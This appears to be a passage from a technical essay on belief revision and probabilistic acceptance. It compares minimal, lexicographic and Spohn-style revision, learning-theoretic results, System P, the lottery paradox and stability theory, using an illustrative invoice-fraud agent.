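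*Iterated belief revision* (Liberatore, 2025) describes a case in which forgetting is right. A hunter believes that a bird is red because a postman said he had seen a red bird in a thicket. When the hunter finds no bird there, he should also give up the belief about its colour. This case and the engineer's have the same logical form, since one report contains two facts and a later report contradicts one of them. No postulate based only on this form can handle both correctly. The cases differ in how the facts depend on each other, which a record of reasons can represent. A designer who has only an ordering can sometimes get the intended result by splitting the report. If the engineer receives "the adder works" and "the multiplier works" as separate reports, C2 no longer requires her to give up the belief that the multiplier works.

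### How one contradiction can erase everything

The four postulates permit *minimal revision*, which Craig Boutilier proposed in 1993 as "natural revision". The agent finds the most plausible situations in which the report is true, moves them to the front of the ordering, and leaves the rest unchanged. No other method that satisfies the AGM postulates changes the ordering less.

Darwiche and Pearl imagine an observer who sees a strange animal that looks like a bird. It comes closer, and she sees that it is red. An expert then concludes that it is a mammal. She should still believe that it is red, because its colour has nothing to do with whether it is a bird. Suppose she starts with no opinions and uses minimal revision. The first observation makes birds more plausible than mammals. The second ranks a red bird above other birds but leaves the ranking of mammals unchanged, so a red mammal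 and a brown one remain equally plausible. When the expert rules out birds, these mammals are the most plausible possibilities left, and she loses her belief that the animal is red.

Jin and Thielscher trace this to a general property. If a new report contradicts what the agent believes after the previous one, minimal revision leaves the agent with the beliefs it would have had without the previous report. An invoice agent that started with no opinions, came to believe that a supplier was German and then learned fifty other facts about it would lose all fifty on hearing that the supplier is Austrian. Satisfying postulates C1 to C4 does not prevent this loss, because minimal revision satisfies them all.

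Their repair is a postulate of *independence*:

If learning β would not make the agent reject μ, then an agent that has learned μ still believes μ after learning β.

Independence requires that if a situation where μ is true was at least as plausible in the ordering as one where μ is false, it becomes strictly more plausible after revision by μ. Seeing red must therefore make the red mammal more plausible than the brown one, so the observer keeps her belief about the colour. Given the AGM postulates, independence implies C3 and C4 and rules out minimal revision.

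*Lexicographic revision* satisfies independence by moving every situation where the report is true ahead of every situation where it is false, while keeping the old order within each group. Jin and Thielscher think this suits only an agent with full confidence in its evidence.

### Three reports in numbers

Wolfgang Spohn's *ranking functions* allow a report to move situations by a limited amount. Kern-Isberner and Spohn (2024), in *Inductive Reasoning, Conditionals, and Belief Dynamics*, define a ranking function κ as one that gives each situation ω a whole number from 0 upwards, or infinity, with at least one situation at 0. The number is the degree to which the agent disbelieves the situation. A statement A has the rank of the most plausible situation in which it is true:

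κ(A) = min{κ(ω) : A is true in ω}

The agent believes A when κ(¬A) is greater than 0, and the size of κ(¬A) is the firmness of the belief. If the agent learns A for certain, it discards every situation where A is false and lowers the others until the best of them is at 0:

κ(ω | A) = κ(ω) − κ(A)

For a report that could be wrong, Spohn's more general rule keeps all the situations and assigns the report a firmness *n*:

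- If A is true in ω, the new rank is κ(ω) − κ(A).
- If A is false in ω, the new rank is κ(ω) − κ(¬A) + *n*.

Suppose the invoice agent tracks two suppliers, Ames and Brook. Suppliers normally keep the same bank, so a change by one has rank 1 and a change by both has rank 2. The agent then receives three reports, each with firmness 2.

| Who has changed banks | Start | "Ames has changed" | "Brook has changed" | "Ames has not changed" |
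|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Ames only | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Brook only | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Just before the report about Brook, the best situation in which Brook has changed banks is "both", at rank 1. The agent subtracts 1 from the ranks of "both" and "Brook only", which gives 0 and 2. The best situation in which Brook has not changed banks is already at rank 0, so the agent just adds 2 to the ranks of "Ames only" and "neither". After the last report, the agent has given up its belief about Ames and still believes, with firmness 2, that Brook has changed banks.

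If a second report about Brook arrives with firmness 2, Spohn's rule changes nothing, because it sets the firmness to 2 whatever it was before. Jin and Thielscher propose *reinforcement revision*, which adds the new firmness to the old, raising it to 4. They recommend this for independent sources. Adding is a mistake if the second message just forwards the first. A thief could then make the agent very sure of a false account number by sending the same email ten times.

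### The same reports under three methods

*Conditioning*, in the sense used here, treats every report as certain and permanently deletes the situations that do not fit it. From the same starting order, the three methods lead to these beliefs about who has changed banks:

| Report | Conditioning | Lexicographic revision | Minimal revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames has changed | Ames only | Ames only | Ames only |
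| Brook has changed | Both | Both | Brook only |
| Ames has not changed | No situation left | Brook only | Brook only |

Conditioning fails at the correction because it has already deleted every situation in which Ames kept its bank. Minimal revision goes wrong one step earlier. After the report about Ames, it ranks the situations, from most to least plausible, as "Ames only", "neither", "Brook only" and "both". The most plausible situation that fits the next report is "Brook only", so the agent stops believing that Ames has changed, although the two reports are compatible. It ends with the right answer only because the report about Ames was false.

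Lexicographic revision does best here, but Liberatore shows that it can never make two situations equally plausible once they differ, although it can reverse their order. In this example, "Ames only" and "Brook only" start out equally plausible, and the first report permanently separates them. From then on no two situations are tied, so the agent always has a definite opinion about both suppliers, however often the reports contradict each other. This is a problem for an agent that should ask for help when it is undecided. Other methods can restore ties, and Liberatore suggests combining methods to get the abilities a task requires.

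### Predicting the future by forgetting the past

The philosopher Kevin Kelly proved that a learner using some revision methods built on a strict idea of minimal change cannot both predict the future and remember the past. He called this problem *inductive amnesia*.

For example, suppose the agent notes each month whether a supplier uses its old account or its new one. Over three months, there are eight possible histories. The agent ranks "always old" as the most plausible, followed by "always new", then the histories with one switch, then those with two. In fact, the supplier uses the old account in January and switches to the new one for good in February.

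Under minimal revision, January's report changes nothing. In February, "always new" is the most plausible history that fits the report, so the agent moves it to the top of its ranking. The agent correctly predicts the new account for March, but also believes the supplier used the new account in January, and might try to recall January's payment.

The agent could instead start with all eight histories tied. It would then remember both reports, because only histories that fit both would remain in front. But one of those histories has the new account in March and the other has the old one, so the agent could not make a prediction for March. Lexicographic revision with the original ordering puts "old, new, new" in front, so the agent remembers both reports and predicts March correctly.

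A designer could make minimal revision work in this case by ranking "old, new, new" above "always new", but no ordering would make it work in the case of Ames and Brook.

### What each method can learn

Formal learning theory studies how an agent should use observations to reach correct and informative conclusions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Formal Learning Theory*, 2002). *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision* (Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, 2019) applies the theory to the three methods. The agent has a list of possible situations, which may be infinite and includes the true one. It receives an endless stream of observations that is *sound*, meaning every observation is true, and *complete*, meaning every true observation eventually appears. A method *identifies* the true situation *in the limit* if an agent using it eventually believes that exactly that situation is the true one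 and never changes its mind again. A problem is learnable if some method can do this whichever situation is true.

Baltag and colleagues prove that conditioning and lexicographic revision can each solve every learnable problem, given a suitable starting order, but that minimal revision cannot. Their counterexample is structured like the Ames and Brook case, except that it omits the situation "neither" and allows only two observations, "Ames has changed" and "Brook has changed". If "both" ranks ahead of "Ames only" and only Ames has changed, every observation fits "both", so the agent never abandons it. The same holds for Brook, and ties leave the agent undecided, so "both" must rank last. But then, if both suppliers have changed and the observations alternate, the agent under minimal revision switches between "Ames only" and "Brook only" forever. Conditioning with the same order settles on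 "both" once the agent has seen both observations.

The starting order matters because this agent never observes that something is absent. If it starts by believing that both have changed when only Ames has, no observation will ever count against that belief. It should therefore prefer the situation that makes the fewest observations true. *Truth-Tracking by Belief Merge* (Gierasimczuk and Skafte, 2026) compares this preference to Occam's razor. An invoice agent with this preference assumes that a supplier uses only the accounts the agent has seen.

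Some problems can be solved only with a plausibility order that has no most plausible situation. Suppose an agent is trying to learn a whole number, and every observation has the form "the number is at most *k*". If the number is 8, the agent will see "at most 8", "at most 9" and so on. If it first guesses 5 and keeps its beliefs whenever the evidence fits them, it will stay at 5, because every observation fits. To succeed, the agent has to prefer larger numbers to smaller ones, and there is no largest number to start from. Most work on belief revision assumes an order with a most plausible level, but Baltag and colleagues show that agents limited to such orders cannot learn everything that is learnable.

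*Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025) identifies classes of problems that minimal revision can solve. In one, each situation has a finite set of observations that are true together only in that situation. In another, there are finitely many situations and every observable statement has an observable negation. Baltag and colleagues give a four-situation example to show that minimal revision fails even with negative observations. Their example is consistent with the second result because it includes the observations *p* and *q* without "not *p*" and "not *q*". Once these are added, minimal revision can learn all four situations.

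For the first class, Baccini and colleagues start the agent with every situation tied, so that it waits until the evidence has eliminated all but one. Because no situation ranks above another, the agent has no defaults, and until the evidence is in, it cannot even assume that an ordinary invoice is genuine. Some problems allow other starting orders.

Real observations also contain errors. Baltag and colleagues consider streams with finitely many false observations, each of which a later true observation corrects. Conditioning fails on these streams because one false report can permanently delete the true situation. Lexicographic revision still succeeds if the agent can observe both statements and their negations. Their proof shows that a correction cancels the error. In the Ames and Brook example, all three reports together leave the same ordering as the last two alone.

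A noisy sensor might satisfy this condition, but a thief has no reason to. Lexicographic revision always accepts the latest report, so the agent may believe a thief's false message indefinitely if nobody corrects it.

### When several agents share the evidence

Gierasimczuk and Skafte extend the theory to a team whose members start with the same ordering but see different parts of the evidence. If the members use conditioning, the team can discard every situation that any member has ruled out. It then learns whatever a single agent with all the evidence would learn.

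Pooling is harder with lexicographic revision, because its users never rule anything out. Majority voting does not work. Suppose three agents assume that Ames has kept its bank, and only one sees the notice of a change. The other two see nothing that contradicts their assumption, so they outvote the informed agent forever. Exceptions are rare, so most of a team will usually have missed any particular one.

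Gierasimczuk and Skafte propose giving priority to any change a member has made to the shared starting order. They conjecture, but have not proved, that this lets a team using lexicographic revision learn from true observations. The method can still give the wrong answer when one member sees an error and another sees the correction. In that case the team also needs to know which report came later.

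### Adding an exception or dropping the rule

So far the agent has chosen among situations that somebody listed in advance. A learner also has to construct its rules, and when one fails it must decide whether to add an exception or start again. *Inductive logic programming* is a branch of machine learning that builds logical rules from examples and background facts. Given genuine invoices, fraudulent ones and a description of each, a program can learn a default with exceptions as follows:

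1. Start with the broadest rule, that every invoice is genuine.
2. Add the condition that best separates genuine invoices from fraudulent ones, such as "it comes from a known supplier", and continue while further conditions help.
3. If the rule still covers some frauds, swap the roles and search for a rule that picks out those frauds.
4. Attach this new rule to the original one as an exception.
5. Treat the exception in the same way, since it may have exceptions too.

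The result might be that an invoice from a known supplier is genuine unless it is abnormal, and that an invoice is abnormal if it has new bank details and came from a new email address. With negation as failure, the agent can rely on the rule without first proving that an invoice is normal.

If the program decides when to stop by counting only its mistakes, it can keep adding exceptions until it has memorized every case. A *description-length* score also penalizes exceptions. It adds the bits needed to state the rule to the bits needed to identify the cases the rule gets wrong, and the program keeps the rule with the lowest total.

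Suppose a new batch of 1,000 invoices from known suppliers contains 12 frauds. Ten of the frauds have both new bank details and a new email address, as does one genuine invoice. The program can use 32 yes-or-no features, so each condition in a rule takes 6 bits: 5 to name the feature and 1 to state whether it must be present or absent. Stating the number of mistakes the rule makes takes about 10 bits. Identifying which *k* invoices it gets wrong takes log₂ C(1000, *k*) bits, where C(1000, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* invoices from 1,000.

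| Description | Mistakes | Bits for conditions | Bits for mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All are genuine | 12 | 0 | 10 + 91 | 101 |
| All are genuine except those with new details and a new address | 3 | 12 | 10 + 27 | 49 |
| No rule, each invoice labelled separately | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The exception saves far more bits than the 12 needed to state it. Another exception with two conditions would also take 12 bits, but if it explained only one of the two remaining frauds, it would save only about 8, so the program should leave that fraud unexplained.

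Suppose criminals alter the supplier file, and 20 of the next 40 invoices are fraudulent with no feature to distinguish them. Keeping the rule takes about 5 bits to record the number of mistakes and 37 to identify them, or 42 in total. Labelling the 40 invoices separately takes only 40 bits, so the program drops the rule.

For payments, this is far too late. If only 4 of the 40 were fraudulent, keeping the rule would take about 22 bits, and the rule would still score better at a fraud rate of 10 percent. Scoring this way can also reject a useful exception. Among the agent's original 1,000 invoices, predicting fraud whenever the bank details had changed would have raised the number of mistakes from 4 to 18, because 17 of the 20 invoices with changed details were genuine. A 15 percent risk of fraud is still a good reason to check. The score counts an unnecessary telephone call and a stolen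 payment as equal mistakes, so a designer has to either weight them by their cost or let the exception withdraw the conclusion "genuine" without asserting "fraudulent", as an undercutting defeater does.

### Success without a deadline

Identification in the limit guarantees that the agent's beliefs become correct at some finite point, but it doesn't limit how long that takes. If both suppliers have changed banks, a complete stream of true reports must eventually include the one about Brook, but any finite number of reports about Ames may come first, and the false belief can persist throughout. A method could ignore its first million observations and still meet the definition if it took them into account afterwards.

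The agent may also be unable to tell that it has reached the truth. Baccini and colleagues contrast this with *finite identification*, in which the agent makes a single guess and knows that it is right. This is possible only if, for every situation, some finite set of true observations rules out all the others. A generalization such as "this supplier never changes banks" cannot be confirmed this way, because any finite run of invoices with the same bank details also fits a supplier that will change banks next year.

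*The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry* uses efficiency criteria to choose among methods that succeed in the long run. It applies them to Nelson Goodman's riddle about why people who have seen only green emeralds expect the next one to be green. The same evidence fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are "grue", meaning that those examined before a certain date are green and the rest are blue. Efficient methods predict green. Counting changes of mind helps show why. If the colour can switch at most once, an agent that predicts green changes its mind at most once, when it sees a blue emerald. An agent that predicts a switch on a particular date must change its mind if the date passes without one, and again if the switch comes later. By the same reasoning, the invoice agent should expect a supplier to keep its current account until there is evidence of a change.

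Efficiency in this sense still does not set a deadline for retracting a false rule. To set one, the agent needs an assumption about how often evidence of failure appears, which a plausibility ordering does not contain. If each invoice independently had at least a 5 percent chance of revealing that a rule had failed, the chance that 60 invoices in a row would reveal nothing would be less than 5 percent.

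## How probability handles the same problem

An agent that reasons with probabilities can change its mind about an invoice without withdrawing any rule. Its *credence* in a statement is its degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Based on the record of 1,000 past invoices, its credence that a bill from a known supplier is fraudulent is 0.4 percent, rising to 15 percent if it learns that the bank details have changed. The two figures are consistent because the first is for all bills from known suppliers and the second is only for those with changed bank details.

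When situations have probabilities, conditioning also scales up those that fit the evidence, so that they again add up to 1. The credence in A given evidence E is:

P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E)

A further piece of evidence can move this figure up or down, so conditional probability is nonmonotonic. There is a limit to how far it can move. If A is what the agent knows and F is the failure of its usual conclusion, then:

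P(F | A and E) ≤ P(F | A) / P(E | A)

Details had changed on 2 percent of past invoices, so learning of a change could raise the chance of fraud from 0.4 percent to at most 20 percent. Details were unchanged on the other 98 percent, so learning that there was no change could raise it to at most 0.41 percent. New information can greatly weaken a well-supported conclusion only if that information was itself unlikely, which is a numerical version of cautious monotony.

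### Defaults as probabilities close to 1

Ernest Adams in 1975, and later Judea Pearl, used conditional probability to define what a default means. *Belief Functions and Default Reasoning* (2013) explains that they read "if α, normally β" as the condition that P(β | α) is greater than 1 − ε, where ε is an arbitrarily small positive number. A new default follows from a list of defaults if we can make its probability as close to 1 as we like by making the probabilities of the listed defaults close enough to 1.

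The rules of inference that pass this test are the ones Kraus and colleagues call System P. The last column of the table gives the conclusion's lowest possible probability if each default among the premises has a probability of only 90 percent.

| Rule | Premises | Conclusion | Lowest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | None | α ⇒ α | 100% |
| Left logical equivalence | α ⇒ γ, and α is equivalent to β | β ⇒ γ | 90% |
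| Right weakening | α ⇒ β, and β entails γ | α ⇒ γ | 90% |
| And | α ⇒ β and α ⇒ γ | α ⇒ (β and γ) | 80% |
| Or | α ⇒ γ and β ⇒ γ | (α or β) ⇒ γ | about 82% |
| Cautious monotony | α ⇒ β and α ⇒ γ | (α and β) ⇒ γ | about 89% |

As the probabilities of the premises approach 100 percent, so do those of all the conclusions. *Precise Propagation of Upper and Lower Probability Bounds in System P* discusses how, with ordinary probabilities, some of the rules lower the guaranteed probability a little at each step. Ten uses of "And" on defaults of 90 percent could reduce a conclusion's guaranteed probability to zero.

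System P gives precedence to narrower rules without any added ranking. If birds normally fly, penguins normally do not, and penguins are birds, then by cautious monotony something that is both a penguin and a bird normally does not fly. The opposite conclusion does not follow, because the rule about birds has a high probability only among birds in general. The same premises imply that penguins are rare among birds. If 99 percent of birds fly and 99 percent of penguins do not, penguins can make up at most about 1 percent of birds. According to the summary of Pearl's chapter *Logic and Probability*, multiple extensions do not arise when rules are read as probabilities in this way.

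Preference orderings of situations, which have nothing to do with frequencies, lead to the same six rules. Friedman and Halpern, in *Plausibility Measures and Default Reasoning*, show that this agreement, which Pearl called remarkable, is almost inevitable. They consider any way of comparing how plausible sets of situations are, and find one condition that makes the rules sound. The condition is that, for any three sets, no two of which overlap, if the first and second together are more plausible than the third, and the first and third together are more plausible than the second, then the first alone must be more plausible than the other two combined. Ordinary probability breaks this condition. If the sets have probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 percent, the first combined with either of the others has 70 percent against 30 for the remaining set, but the first alone has only 40 percent against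 60 for the other two.

System P yields too few conclusions. Goldszmidt and Pearl (1996), in *Qualitative probabilities for default reasoning, belief revision, and causal modeling*, point out that we would like to infer "red birds normally fly" from "birds normally fly". System P does not allow this inference, because red birds might be so rare that the probability that a bird flies would stay high even if every red bird were flightless. Their remedy is System Z, whose ranking supports the inference.

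A rank of *n* stands for a probability of roughly ε to the power *n*, where ε is a small number. If ε is one in a hundred, rank 1 means a probability of about one in a hundred, and rank 2 about one in ten thousand. Multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding their ranks, and adding probabilities corresponds to taking the lowest rank. The ranking functions of the previous section therefore keep only the order of magnitude of each probability.

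This makes the arithmetic simple, but it ignores how small risks accumulate. If each of 1,000 invoices independently has a 0.4 percent chance of being fraudulent, the chance of at least one fraud is about 98 percent. With ranks, each individual fraud has rank 1, and so does "at least one of them is fraudulent", so the agent still believes that all 1,000 are genuine. Goldszmidt and Pearl think such deviations are usually tolerable in everyday reasoning, where chains of inference are short. That is reasonable for a single invoice, but a company setting aside money for losses would need to calculate with probabilities.

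### Thresholds and the lottery paradox

No learned rule has a probability arbitrarily close to 1, so a designer may prefer to set a fixed threshold for acceptance. *Acceptance* means treating a statement as true in further reasoning, which is different from giving it a high credence. Under the *Lockean* rule, named after John Locke, an agent accepts every statement whose probability is at least a threshold *t*, where *t* is less than 1.

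Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox shows that an agent that accepts every claim with a probability of at least *t* can end up with a contradiction. Let *t* be 99 percent, and take a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner. Each ticket has a 99 percent chance of losing, so the agent accepts, for each ticket, that it will lose. If the agent may combine the claims it accepts, it accepts that every ticket will lose, while also being certain that one will win. Raising *t* to any value below 100 percent doesn't solve the problem, because the same contradiction arises in a lottery with at least 1/(1 − *t*) tickets.

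Kyburg concluded that an agent should not always combine its accepted statements. This position is consistent, but it loses most of the benefit of acceptance, because a planner could not rely on two accepted premises at once without consulting the probabilities again.

Others have tried to exclude lottery statements with a special clause. Pollock, for instance, would withhold belief from any statement that belongs to an inconsistent set whose members all exceed the threshold. Genin's *Full & Partial Belief* sets out Korb's argument that this excludes almost everything. If A is any statement above the threshold but not certain, such as "this supplier is solvent", then for each ticket the statement "either A is false or this ticket loses" is also above the threshold, because it is at least as probable as the ticket's losing. Together with A, these statements imply that all the tickets lose.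 So A belongs to an inconsistent set of probable statements, and the agent may not believe it.

An agent could instead accept only what has probability 1. Peter Gärdenfors showed that its beliefs would satisfy the AGM postulates wherever conditioning is defined. But conditioning never lowers a probability of 1, so the agent could never retract anything it had accepted. If its probabilities are taken literally, the agent should also bet a million dollars to win one dollar on anything it believes.

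### Why AGM revision and conditioning come apart

Suppose an agent reasons with accepted beliefs during the day, because they are quick to use, and updates its probabilities overnight. It would be awkward if its beliefs were different the next morning even though it had learned nothing new. Genin uses a similar example to explain *tracking*. An acceptance rule tracks conditioning if revising the accepted beliefs by E always gives the same result as conditioning the probabilities on E and then applying the rule.

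Lin and Kelly (2012), in *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning*, proved that no sensible rule can do this with AGM revision when a question has three or more possible answers. Their example asks which of two friends owns a Ford, given that at most one does. Nogot has shown his car keys and Havit has done nothing. With figures that Genin uses for a similar case, the credences are:

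| Who owns a Ford | At first | After learning that Nogot does not |
|---|---|---|
| Nogot | 60% | 0% |
| Havit | 30% | 75% |
| Nobody | 10% | 25% |

Suppose the agent accepts one of two remaining answers only when the odds favour it by more than 5 to 1. From the same starting point, the agent might learn any one of three things.

1. It learns that Havit does not own a Ford. The odds of Nogot against nobody are 6 to 1, so it accepts that Nogot does. AGM's Inclusion postulate allows this only if it follows from the old beliefs and the news. The agent must therefore have believed already that one of the two friends owns a Ford.
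2. It learns that Nogot does not own one. The odds of Havit against nobody are only 3 to 1, so it should suspend judgement. But if the news was compatible with its old beliefs, Vacuity makes it keep the belief that one of the two owns a Ford, and so conclude that Havit does. The only escape is that the news was incompatible, which means the agent already believed that Nogot owns the Ford.
3. It learns that somebody owns one. This fits the belief about Nogot, so Vacuity makes the agent keep it. But the odds of Nogot against Havit are 2 to 1, and the agent requires better than 5 to 1.

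No set of initial beliefs satisfies all three demands. Changing the required odds does not help, because any odds above 1 to 1 produce the same conflict for some credences. Lin and Kelly's theorem covers every "sensible" rule, meaning one that never accepts a contradiction, accepts each answer over some range of credences, accepts something short of a complete answer over another range, and does not drop an accepted answer merely because that answer becomes more probable. An agent that almost always picked a complete answer would escape the theorem, but it would hardly ever be undecided, and being undecided is one natural time to ask a human.

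The problem comes from the part of Vacuity that protects old beliefs when new information is compatible with them, which Lin and Kelly call Preservation. The belief that somebody owns a Ford rested mainly on the evidence about Nogot. Once that evidence proves misleading, the agent has little reason to keep the belief, even though Havit might still own one. AGM had the same difficulty with undercutting defeaters, and probability handles it without recording which reason supported which belief. Lin's *Belief Revision Theory* also adapts the example of the three composers into a direct counterexample to Preservation.

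### Acceptance by odds

Lin and Kelly's rule ranks one answer above another when it is more than *t* times as probable, and leaves the two unranked otherwise. The agent accepts that the truth is among the answers that no other answer outranks. To revise, it deletes the answers that new information rules out and keeps the ranking of the rest.

With *t* set at 5, "Nogot" outranks "nobody" because the odds between them are 6 to 1, and no other pair of answers is ranked. The agent accepts that Nogot or Havit owns a Ford. When it learns that Nogot does not, "Havit" and "nobody" remain, neither outranks the other, and the agent suspends judgement between them. Conditioning first gives the same result, because it leaves the odds between the remaining answers unchanged. The agent also doesn't need to consult the probabilities again. It only has to store the ranking, and a question with three answers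 has only nineteen possible rankings. *A geo-logical solution to the lottery paradox, with applications to conditional logic* (Kelly and Lin, 2012) shows that the rules it recommends validate exactly Adams's logic, so the rules for probabilities near 1 also hold in an account of ordinary probabilities.

Besides losing Preservation, this approach can lead an agent to accept something that is probably false. Goodman and Salow (2023), in *Belief Revision from Probability*, describe a deck of cards that is 90 percent likely to be ordinary and 10 percent likely to be a trick deck made up of 52 aces of spades. Suppose the question is whether the deck is fair and, if so, which card the agent will draw. Each of the 52 "fair" answers has a probability of about 1.7 percent, and the "trick" answer has a probability of 10 percent. The "trick" answer is nearly 6 times as probable as any other, so with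 *t* at 5 the agent accepts that the deck is a trick deck, even though this is 90 percent likely to be false.

If the question is only whether the deck is fair, the same rule accepts that it is. What the rule accepts therefore depends on how the designer divides up the possibilities. An invoice agent that listed every innocent reason for a change of bank details separately, but treated fraud as a single possibility, could accept that the change was fraudulent on a credence of 15 percent.

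### Stable belief and its scepticism

Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory keeps the AGM postulates but makes belief harder to acquire. As Genin describes the theory, an agent believes a statement exactly when the statement's probability stays above a threshold of at least one half no matter what the agent learns, as long as the new information is compatible with its beliefs.

In the Ford example, a threshold of 70 percent lets the agent believe that somebody owns a Ford, because its credence starts at 90 percent and would still be 75 percent if it learned that Nogot doesn't own one. A threshold of 80 percent rules out the belief even at the start, because the news about Nogot would lower the agent's credence below the threshold. Beliefs that pass such a test can obey Preservation, since no compatible news can overturn them. Lin and Kelly note that Leitgeb obtains half of the tracking condition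 for a sensible AGM rule: an agent that conditions first will believe everything it would believe after revision, and possibly more.

The theory solves the lottery paradox by forbidding the belief that any particular ticket will lose. If the agent learned that the winner was either ticket 1 or ticket 2, its credence that ticket 1 loses would fall to one half.

This caution is harder to defend in other cases. Genin reports an example from Kelly and Lin in which a doctor gives a patient a probability of 1/2 of surviving exactly one month, 1/4 of surviving exactly two, 1/8 of surviving exactly three, and so on. The probability that he dies within the year is over 99.9 percent, yet the doctor is not allowed to believe that he will. If she believed he would survive at most *n* months, where *n* is the smallest number for which she believed this, then learning that he had survived at least *n*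 would make her credence in that limit exactly one half. But if a tiny amount of probability is moved from the third month to the first, she is allowed to believe that he will be dead within two months. An agent would be hard to supervise if its beliefs could change this much after an imperceptible change in its estimates.

### Keeping the most probable possibilities

A different rule keeps possibilities in order from most to least probable until their total probability reaches the threshold. Equally probable possibilities are kept or dropped together. The agent accepts whatever is true in all the possibilities it has kept. It therefore accepts everything that follows from its accepted beliefs, and each belief is at least as probable as the threshold, which rules out the mistake about the trick deck. Goodman and Salow define the rule for the answers to a question, and Delgrande, in *Revising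 Beliefs on the Basis of Evidence*, applies it to possible situations whose probabilities change with reports from an imperfect sensor.

Delgrande finds that few AGM postulates still hold. Closure, Consistency and Extensionality do. Success holds only after a report has been repeated enough times, since one report from an imperfect sensor may not be convincing. Inclusion, Vacuity, Superexpansion and Subexpansion can all fail, and of Darwiche and Pearl's four postulates for repeated revision, only C3 holds.

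We can read one of his counterexamples as a story about an invoice. An agent is 92 percent confident that a bill is genuine, and its threshold for accepting a claim is 90 percent. Half of genuine bills come with a message marked urgent, as do three quarters of fraudulent ones. A mail filter that is right 90 percent of the time reports that this message is urgent. The probability that the bill is genuine falls to 89.1 percent, so the agent stops accepting it as genuine. The filter's report contradicted none of the agent's beliefs, so AGM would require the agent to keep them all. For an agent that pays bills, the probabilistic answer seems better, though any threshold makes some small changes in probability look large.

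Delgrande also shows that the conflict disappears if the reports are so nearly certain that they outweigh every difference in the initial probabilities. The method then becomes lexicographic revision and satisfies all eight postulates, so AGM suits an agent that can trust its sources almost completely.

Goodman and Salow work out which principles remain when the evidence is certain. Their logic is weaker than AGM and stronger than that of the Lockean rule. Cautious monotony still holds, so an agent that learns something it already believed loses no beliefs, though it may gain some. Suppose someone will flip a fair coin until it lands heads, and the threshold for belief is 99 percent. The agent believes that heads will come within seven flips, which is 99.2 percent probable. If it learns for certain that this is true, the probability of heads within six flips rises from 98.4 to 99.2 percent,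 and it comes to believe that too. If it instead sees the first flip land tails, it believes only that heads will come within eight flips, and so gives up its belief in seven even though the tails did not contradict it.

New evidence can reverse a belief even when the two are compatible. Suppose the threshold is 85 percent and the only question is whether the deck of cards is fair. The agent starts by believing that it is, then draws the ace of spades. This draw is possible with a fair deck but 52 times as likely with the trick deck. The probability of the trick deck rises to just over 85 percent, so the agent now believes the deck is a trick deck. Goodman and Salow observe that such reversals cannot happen when the question is so detailed that the evidence does nothing except rule out answers. But a very detailed question can prevent useful beliefs. Before 100 flips of a fair coin, every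 exact sequence is equally likely, so an agent that asks which sequence will occur cannot even believe that there will be at most 90 heads.

### What numbers add and what they cost

The strongest reason to use probabilities for retraction is that they let weak evidence accumulate. Suppose an invoice has three unusual features, each five times as common among frauds as among genuine bills, and independent of the others within each group. Multiplying the odds of fraud by five for each feature raises them from 4:996 to 500:996, a probability of about 33 percent. An agent with default rules might pay the invoice because none of the features contradicts its conclusion. But if all three features have a single harmless cause, such as the supplier's new accounting software, they are not independent, and multiplying the factors counts the same evidence three times.

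An agent can also weight possible losses by its credences to compare the expected loss from paying the bill with that from checking it. It cannot do this if it has only concluded that the bill is genuine.

The same probability can rest on very different evidence. Genin describes Julia Staffel's example of drawing marbles from a jar of unknown composition. After 19 black marbles in 20 draws, it is reasonable to have a credence of 95 percent that the last one drawn will be black. After 900,000 in a million, the credence is 90 percent, which is lower but much harder to shift. The invoice agent's figure of 15 percent resembles the first case because it comes from 20 invoices. An agent that stores only the figure cannot tell how far new evidence should move it. Storing a distribution over possible fraud rates solves this, but requires the agent to learn and compute more.

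Lara Buchak discusses a case in which a bus hits a parked car at night. In one version, the evidence is that the blue company runs 90 percent of the buses in the area. In the other, a witness who is right 90 percent of the time says that the bus was blue. The credence is the same in both versions, but Buchak argues that only the witness justifies outright belief. If she is right, probabilities alone cannot determine what an agent should believe. A truth maintenance system would at least preserve the difference between the two kinds of evidence, because it records the reasons for each belief.

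Defaults need far less information than probabilities do. With 32 yes-or-no features, there are more than four billion kinds of invoice, so a record of 1,000 invoices cannot supply a separate probability for each kind. The designer has to assume that many features are independent, and that assumption, like a default, can be wrong without anyone noticing. In *Probabilistic Semantics and Defaults*, Neufeld and Poole (2013) object to many probabilistic readings of defaults because these readings require the numbers that defaults were meant to avoid. They propose recording only which statements raise the probability of others and which statements are independent. A designer who doesn't know how common fraud is may still know that new bank details make it more likely.

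Defaults are also easier for people to inspect. An auditor can read "pay known suppliers unless the bank details have changed", see that it omits changes of email address, and add the exception. In a probabilistic model, the same omission may be a missing dependence between two variables or one badly estimated number among thousands. A system can combine the two approaches, using probabilities to choose which defaults are worth having and then following those defaults in routine work.

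### What conditioning cannot reach

Conditioning on evidence moves probability only among the explanations an agent can already consider, which make up its *hypothesis space*. It cannot add a new explanation, and an explanation with probability zero stays at zero however much evidence supports it.

The formula fails when something happens that the agent gave probability zero, because it then has to divide zero by zero. In Delgrande's system, when a sensor reports something the agent considers impossible, the agent keeps its beliefs unchanged if the sensor is fallible and ends up in an incoherent state if the report counts as certain. Gärdenfors required that an agent be able to revise by any consistent statement, even one with probability zero, but his postulates do not determine the agent's new probabilities. A ranking of situations can help because it orders possibilities the agent does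 not currently take seriously, but it cannot help with possibilities that nobody included in the ranking.

Giving every listed possibility a positive probability avoids the division by zero but leaves a worse problem, *misspecification*, in which no explanation in the hypothesis space is close enough to the truth. Suppose the invoice agent considers two fraud rates for bills that match the supplier file, 0.1 percent and 1 percent, and finds them equally likely. Criminals then alter the file, and 20 of the next 40 matching bills prove fraudulent. This favours the higher rate by a factor of about 8 × 10¹⁹, so the agent becomes practically certain that the rate is 1 percent and expects one fraud in the next 100 bills, when about 50 will be fraudulent.

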